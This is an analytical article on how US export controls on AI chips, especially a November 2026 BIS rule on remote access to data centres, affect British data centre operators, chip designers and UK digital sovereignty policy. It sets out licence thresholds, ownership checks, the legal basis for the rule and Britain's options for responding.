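This favours the first half of the Oxford proposal, control of the computing behind critical functions, over the second. The government has begun to ask for something similar. On 7 July its digital service published a list of challenges for cloud companies, Information Matters reports. The service wants at least two fully equipped cloud regions under British jurisdiction, so that public services could switch between them. It also wants systems that keep working when international connections are limited, but the list does not commit anyone to build any of this.

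The same reasoning gives weaker support for general investment in British technology. The New Contract, a campaign group, says documents it obtained under freedom of information law show that more than a third of the companies backed by the Sovereign AI Fund are American-owned, and that the government attached no conditions to stop them moving abroad. If that is right, part of the fund may bring Britain jobs and tax revenue but little control.

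### Burnham's partnership with the United States

These arguments were still unsettled when Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July. The House of Lords had scheduled a debate for 23 July on how digital policy affects national sovereignty. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's rights online, had proposed a "take note" motion, which lets peers question ministers without deciding anything. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate concluded that Britain had no overall strategy for digital sovereignty and instead tried to build capability in selected technologies.

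The government appears not to have published a reply to the science committee's report by early December. Ministers normally reply to such reports within two months, in this case by early September. By then DSIT had become part of a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

On 22 September Burnham announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems. A taskforce at the Ministry of Defence will work with the Pentagon's AI office on systems both countries' forces can use together, and on protecting infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space", according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Neither that article nor Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes any commitment to supply chips, give British orders priority or exempt Britain from export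 controls.

The partnership might still make a cut-off less likely. If British and American forces came to depend on the same systems, the Pentagon would have a reason to oppose an order that disrupted Britain's use of them. But this would protect military computing first, and universities and start-ups might not benefit.

When Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, he said the United States was committed to a "secure and reliable supply of the best AI hardware and software" for Britain. That is the closest thing to an American promise on chips, but it was only verbal, and the text of the deal contained no such guarantee. Nine months later the Commerce Department cut off some of the best software, which is a reason not to rely on his assurance about hardware.

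Burnham has also offered Britain as an "honest broker" for worldwide standards on advanced AI and plans to make them the main subject of the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump rejects such global rules. Agreed standards could give Washington less reason for sudden bans, but only if it accepted them.

In other respects Burnham has continued Kendall's approach. When the state invested in Fractile in November, the Cabinet Office said this was partly to reduce dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains". The next day Narayan and Norway's digital minister agreed to explore cooperation on computing, including hosting "national compute assets" and testing new AI chips from either country (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway has cheap electricity, which Britain lacks, but no substitute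 for Nvidia's chips. In early December Narayan was in Delhi to promote a partnership that would combine British semiconductor research with India's state-backed chip programme (Asianet Newsable, *UK and India Forge Strategic Semiconductor and AI Technology Alliance*), although neither country can yet manufacture a leading AI chip.

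## November 2026: US rules on who may rent chips in British data centres

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who runs a data centre in Britain has needed a US licence to rent 758 or more H100s to companies from China or the other restricted countries. The remote access rule, which BIS published that day, imposes this requirement on British and American operators alike. British customers can still rent any number of chips, but suppliers must now find out who a data centre's customers are before delivering to it. An older control, which BIS reads more broadly than some exporters had, may also require a licence for smaller deals.

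The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip exports by renting chips in third countries, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the US Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the wording suggests that American officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. British officials who want the rule changed may therefore need to persuade others besides BIS.

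### How the control follows the chip

The new BIS control applies to shipments of hardware. Under section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP.

US export controls still apply after the chips are delivered. Suppose a data centre in Slough buys 2,000 H100s for British customers and two years later rents 800 of them to the London subsidiary of a Beijing company. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. American companies get no exemption for their data centres abroad, so Microsoft's British sites face the same limit as Nscale's.

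A supplier that delivers without a licence must tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission (National Law Review, 2026). A British operator that had received this notice would find it hard to claim that it did not know the rule.

The control covers chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It also removes the *de minimis* exemption, under which the EAR usually do not apply to foreign products with only a small share of American content. A company in Manchester that builds its own servers around Nvidia chips cannot rely on this exemption if it knows the servers will go to a restricted use, however much British work went into them.

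### The threshold in H100s and Blackwell chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757 of them stay below 12 million. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is 333 chips.

| Chips rented to a Chinese-owned company in Britain | Total TPP | Licence needed under the new threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s at one site | 12.7 million | Yes |
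| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two unconnected sites | 6.3 million per site | No |
| 300 B200s at one site | 10.8 million | No |
| 350 B200s at one site | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 175 B200s at each of two linked sites | 12.6 million | Yes |

Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in cabinets of 72. Under this threshold, a Chinese-owned company could rent four full cabinets without a licence, but not five.

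BIS appears to add together the capacity rented by all restricted-country customers at a site. If so, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 400 H100s in the same building would put the operator over the limit, even if neither knew about the other. The threshold measures capacity, not time, so renting 800 H100s for a weekend would apparently count the same as renting them for a year.

A customer renting 757 H100s, just under the limit, could perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year if the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. That is about a tenth of the amount at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one British data centre but allows it to train smaller ones.

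The same company could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. It could use all 3,500 to answer customers' questions, because each site can work alone. Training a single model across them would be harder within the rule, because the sites would have to exchange results constantly and BIS might then count them as linked.

### Linked sites and indirect customers

Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources and balance work between them as one pool, which is how cloud companies normally run large sites. Morrison Foerster notes that a digital connection is enough. The definition does not seem limited to one country, so an operator renting a Chinese company 400 H100s in Slough and another 400 at a linked site in Norway might need a licence.

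Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the chips that serve restricted-country customers from the rest. That would make the total easier to count and prove. But an operator that sets aside 700 H100s can't rent them to other customers when they are idle, so it would have to charge more or accept a lower profit.

The rule also covers computing that a data centre provides "for" a restricted-country company through someone else. BIS's explanation mentions customers that train AI models for such a company, take part in training them, or provide models to it. If a Leeds start-up with no Chinese shareholders rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a shopping company in Shenzhen, the rental could need a licence even if the Shenzhen company could never log in to the machines.

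The words "providing models to" could be harder to apply. A British developer might train a model on rented chips for its own customers and later sell a copy to a company in Shanghai. Read broadly, the rule would make the company that rented out the chips responsible for a sale in which it had no part. BIS could reasonably limit this to models built mainly for the restricted-country customer, but the law firms report no such limit.

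The rule could also affect British multinationals. It depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the Shanghai subsidiary of a British drug company might itself count as headquartered in China. If the subsidiary used chips that its parent rented in Slough, the data centre operator would need to know how many it used.

### Checking who owns the customers

A supplier must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers and be able to show that information to BIS. The checks should establish whether people or companies in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. For a delivery to Slough, Nvidia's distributor might ask for the operator's written procedure and evidence that the operator had followed it.

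These checks go further than the licence requirement. Renting to a British software company with a 15% Chinese shareholder would not normally count towards the 12 million, because the company has its headquarters in Britain, but the operator would have to find the shareholding before concluding this. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may also be widening the idea of an ultimate parent to include control without majority ownership, for example through special voting rights.

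Holland & Knight and WilmerHale both read the rule as presuming that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the operator refuses to answer or cannot. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the lack of an answer as a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The second reading gives the supplier more room to obtain the information elsewhere. Under either reading, a cautious supplier would hold back the chips.

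British operators often promise customers confidentiality and may now have to add an exception to their contracts. Large cloud companies already screen customers for sanctions and can extend that screening. A small operator with 300 H100s and no Chinese customers may mainly have to prove to a supplier that it has no such customers.

### Existing contracts and the exemption for recommendations

Data centres that already served restricted-country companies on a large scale before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS will consider applications case by case, National Law Review reports, so an operator cannot assume that it will get a licence or that the decision will come in time.

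BIS wrote that this applies to a "significant volume" of computing but did not define the phrase. A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP is significant. An operator in Slough that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company therefore has good reason to think that the deadline does not apply to it, but cannot be sure. Chips already on their way to a buyer when the rule came out fall under the old terms if they arrive within 30 days.

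The only exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content. A Chinese-owned shopping app could rent 2,000 H100s in Slough to decide which shoes to show British customers, provided the supplier reported the arrangement to BIS. According to A&O Shearman, the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, so the app could not use it for a chatbot that answered questions about the shoes.

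The exemption applies only to computing used exclusively for recommendations. This could be hard to enforce, since the same H100s that rank products can also train a language model. Operators often cannot see what a customer runs, and some customers choose them for that reason. A British host that relied on the exemption would have to trust the customer or monitor its work more closely than usual.

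### The headquarters test as BIS now reads it

The older control is the headquarters test, which since 2023 has required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. In the explanation published with the November rule, BIS says that the test has always covered more than companies that buy or receive the chips, though an exporter might have read it as limited to them.

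BIS also treats a shipment as being for a restricted-country company if that company paid for it, directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre's computing capacity. "Primary" means using more than 50% of the total capacity. This test has no 12 million TPP threshold, so it can apply to the order for 700 H100s.

Whether the purchase needs a licence depends on how many other chips the data centre has. If the operator in Slough buys 1,000 H100s, has no other chips and plans to rent 700 to the Chinese-owned company, that company will use 70% of the capacity and the purchase needs a licence. At a site with 5,000 H100s, the same 700 are 14% of the capacity. The operator would need at least 1,400 H100s in total to keep the customer's share at or below half.

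| Rented to a Chinese-owned company | H100s at the site | Customer's share | New threshold | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1,000 | 70% | No licence | Licence |
| 700 | 5,000 | 14% | No licence | No licence, unless the customer paid for the chips |
| 800 | 5,000 | 16% | Licence | No licence, unless the customer paid for the chips |
| 800 | 1,000 | 80% | Licence | Licence |

Payment could matter even at a large site. Data centre companies often borrow against a long contract, or take money in advance, to buy the chips a customer wants. BIS might call a Chinese customer an indirect purchaser if its deposit funded the order. An ordinary monthly rental fee seems a much weaker basis for that claim, because every customer's fees help pay for the machines.

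Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) raises a further doubt about "bare-metal" servers, which a customer rents whole instead of sharing. If BIS assessed use server by server, a Chinese company renting even one machine with eight H100s would be its exclusive user. The wording about a data centre's capacity fits better with counting the whole site. But an operator that gets this wrong risks a penalty, so some may stop offering such servers to Chinese-owned customers.

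Nvidia has already set a similar limit. In early November it told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Nvidia's terms may therefore restrict a British operator's choice of customers before BIS does.

The two controls also differ in how BIS treats applications. It reviews applications under the new data centre control case by case. Under the general policy that A&O Shearman describes, BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for chips for restricted-country companies, except for certain less powerful chips. The H100 should qualify for the exception because it is below the performance and memory limits that BIS set in January 2026 for sales to China. A B200, at 36,000 TPP, is far above the performance limit of 21,000. If BIS applies this policy to the headquarters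 test, the customer in Slough might get its H100s but probably not B200s.

### What BIS says about past rentals

BIS claims that the headquarters test always had this meaning, and therefore that some earlier shipments broke the law. It advises companies that did not follow the test to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

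A company accused over a past rental could point out that in 2023, the year BIS created the test, the agency publicly asked cloud providers how it should deal with restricted-country customers that rented chips. That request is hard to reconcile with the claim that the test already covered some of those rentals. BIS could answer that it was asking about renting in general, and that a site built for one Chinese company was always different. This distinction is fair, but BIS could have published it in 2023.

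British operators still have reason to take the advice seriously. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million for sending sensors and car software, made outside the United States, to Huawei and its affiliates. BIS had jurisdiction under the foreign direct product rule, which it also uses to claim authority over chips from Taiwan. Bosch paid half the value of the sales even though it had disclosed them itself and cooperated. The maximum penalty is twice the value of a transaction, so an unlicensed order for 700 H100s at $25,000 each could bring a penalty of up to $35 million.

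### Five more countries that need a licence

The rule also requires a licence to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries too high. It will assess each application individually, considering how well the country enforces export controls and works with BIS.

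Britain is not on the list, but the rule will affect British companies' business abroad. A company in Manchester now needs a licence to sell its old H100s to a buyer in Singapore. So does a British cloud company that plans a data centre in Malaysia. An American competitor is exempt as long as its supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This exemption may matter more to British companies that want to expand in Southeast Asia than any of the rule's provisions on Britain.

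The licence requirement could also send business to Britain. Some Chinese companies that rent in Malaysia may look for capacity elsewhere, and a British operator can offer up to 757 H100s without a licence if the customer uses no more than half the site. Britain's high electricity prices will limit the demand. If they did rent in Britain, British operators would earn more, but the US government might start to see Britain as a way round its controls.

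The US commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures such as import restrictions and additions to the Entity List. The week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Britain could offer Washington similar information if it came under suspicion.

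In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into A:5, the group of close partners that includes Britain, and let the UAE's government and certain approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its promise to match investment in American data centres. Membership of A:5 therefore looks more like something governments can negotiate than a fixed judgement of trust. By the same logic, a country that refused an American request might lose its place, although nothing suggests that Britain is close to losing its place.

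### Foundries and British chip designers

British companies that design their own chips face a different part of the rule. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in a Huawei AI processor. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. Foundries must now presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a powerful data centre chip, covered by paragraph a of code 3A090, unless they can show that it is not.

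BIS (2026) lists three main ways a foundry can overcome the presumption. It can deal with a designer that BIS has individually approved, deal with an authorized designer that meets certain published criteria, or go through an approved packaging company. The foundry rule's status became uncertain while BIS was not enforcing the diffusion rule, and in August 2026 the chair of the House committee on China asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

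The November rule tightens the scheme. A foundry or packaging company now needs a licence to ship an advanced 3A090.a chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. TSMC could therefore need a licence to deliver a London start-up's own chips to London, even though it could send Nvidia's chips there without one.

British designers can qualify as authorized because Britain is in groups A:1 and A:5, provided their ultimate parent is not in a restricted country. This condition should not be a problem for Graphcore, whose parent is Japanese, or for the start-ups that hope to supply the next AIRR machine, but it could be for a British design company with a Chinese owner.

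Under the 2025 rule, designers from eligible countries were automatically authorized only until 13 April 2026. After that they had to apply to BIS for individual approval, and remained authorized for 180 days while they waited. BIS published another notice about the scheme on 9 April, so the timetable may have changed. A start-up that expects chips from TSMC in 2027 would be wise to apply well before its first delivery, and to expect the foundry to ask about its owners and customers.

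Where a chip is designed can also matter. BIS removed some of the ways designers can overcome the presumption if they are located in, or have a parent in, the five newly restricted countries or the older groups of concern. A British company that designed a chip at a subsidiary in Singapore would have to check the subsidiary's position as well as its own.

BIS already had authority over any powerful chips that a company such as Olix or Fractile might sell. It can now also delay those chips at the foundry by refusing to recognise the company that designed them.

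### British hosts under the two rules

The November rule formally removed the diffusion rule from the EAR, including its three tiers of countries, its control on model weights and its licence exceptions for allies and small orders. But BIS kept the exception for companies that assemble servers and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

| What a British data centre company wants to do | Diffusion rule, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
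|---|---|---|
| Buy chips for British customers | Sign a certificate; no limit on quantity | No licence, but it must answer the supplier's questions about its customers |
| Rent chips to a Polish company for a very large training run | Prohibited by the certificate | No licence |
| Rent 800 H100s to a Chinese-owned company to run a chatbot | Allowed, unless the use was already prohibited | Licence |
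| Sell to a Swiss owner and keep ordering chips | Licence for large orders | No licence |
| Build a data centre in Malaysia | National cap or US approval for large orders | Licence for every order |
| Send the weights of a very large model to a Swiss customer | Licence, normally refused | No licence |

The new rule is better for most British hosts. They can serve all of Europe, take investment from almost anywhere and grow to any size without American permission.

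However, the new rule is stricter about renting to Chinese companies. The diffusion rule's certificate restricted rentals only for training the largest models. The new threshold applies to every use of the chips except recommendations, and is low enough to cover an ordinary commercial contract. WilmerHale notes that the threshold is less than half the diffusion rule's yearly allowance for small orders, and expects it to affect more companies.

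That comparison is less informative for Britain than it sounds, because the diffusion rule counted every chip that an owner bought, while the new threshold counts only the chips available to restricted-country companies. A British host with 100,000 H100s and no such customers has none that count towards the threshold.

Britain has not regained the written commitment it lost when the US withdrew the diffusion rule. The US now requires no licence for ordinary buyers in a country unless BIS has put that country on a list, and Britain is exempt only because it is not listed. This is simpler day to day, but ministers would have no commitment to cite if the US changed its policy.

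### Whether US law allows it

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. It did not mention renting computing power, which BIS long considered outside its rules.

BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. The bill attracted support from both parties but did not become law. WilmerHale treats the bill as a reason to doubt BIS's authority, since an agency that already had the power would not have needed new legislation. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have, so that nobody can challenge it.

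BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA, and its argument is good for new chips. BIS has long required licences for otherwise harmless goods if the exporter knows that they will go into a missile or a chemical weapon. Requiring a licence for chips that will serve Chinese companies from a data centre in Slough works in the same way, because the American supplier is exporting physical goods and the requirement depends on their use.

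Chips already installed in Britain are a harder case. The 2018 Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. BIS can argue that an operator makes such a transfer when it gives a Chinese-owned company exclusive use of 800 H100s. The operator can reply that it is still the end user, because it owns the chips, runs them and sells the same service as before. BIS's earlier guidance supports the operator, but BIS's argument fits the purpose of the Act better, since exclusive use gives the customer nearly everything that ownership would.

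The 90-day requirement seems to have the weakest legal basis. If a data centre was already renting out its chips before November and continues to do so, nobody ships anything and the use of the chips doesn't change. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not say which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without a licence. BIS may be relying on the threat of future export restrictions, because it can refuse to license new chips without proving that the old arrangement was illegal.

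A British operator would struggle to get a court to settle the matter, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge American agencies. An operator could still argue that BIS had gone beyond its powers, most likely as a defence if BIS tried to punish it. But it would be fighting the agency that decides whether it can buy its next chips, over a customer that might bring in a small part of its revenue. Most operators would give up the customer, even if their lawyers thought BIS had exceeded its powers.

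The British government has opposed American export law before. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop John Brown Engineering, a company in Clydebank, from delivering turbines with American-designed parts to a Soviet gas pipeline. Ministers ordered the company to deliver them under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, and it did. Washington cut the company off from some American technology, then lifted the controls within months. The Act is still in force, but a British data centre that obeyed a similar order today would risk losing its supply of accelerators, and ministers have much less sympathy for the customers involved.

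### British reactions and the comment deadline

Neither the British government nor any British trade body appears to have commented publicly on the rule by early December. This may be because the rule does not affect ordinary British buyers. It may also be that Chinese-owned companies rent few accelerators in Britain, so few operators would lose business, but there seems to be no public count.

Ministers may also be content with the result. Britain has its own controls on military exports to China, and the American rule limits Chinese use of powerful chips in Britain without British legislation. The objection is as much about principle as money, because a foreign agency now decides which lawful customers a British company may serve from a British building, with chips it has already paid for. Parliament has not discussed whether it wants that limit or where it should lie.

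The rule is already in force, but BIS can still amend it and will accept comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing hosts must have their licences. British companies could ask BIS to define "significant volume", to confirm that the term refers to a customer's share across a whole site, and to narrow the duty to investigate customers' own sales of models. A company with plans abroad would benefit most from asking BIS to extend American companies' exemption in Malaysia and the other four countries to companies from A:5.

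Government support would help with that last request, because BIS would be making a concession to countries rather than correcting a detail. Britain could argue that its companies already face the headquarters test at home and that their owners are easy to check. The United States would probably want something in return, such as regular information about who rents accelerators in Britain.
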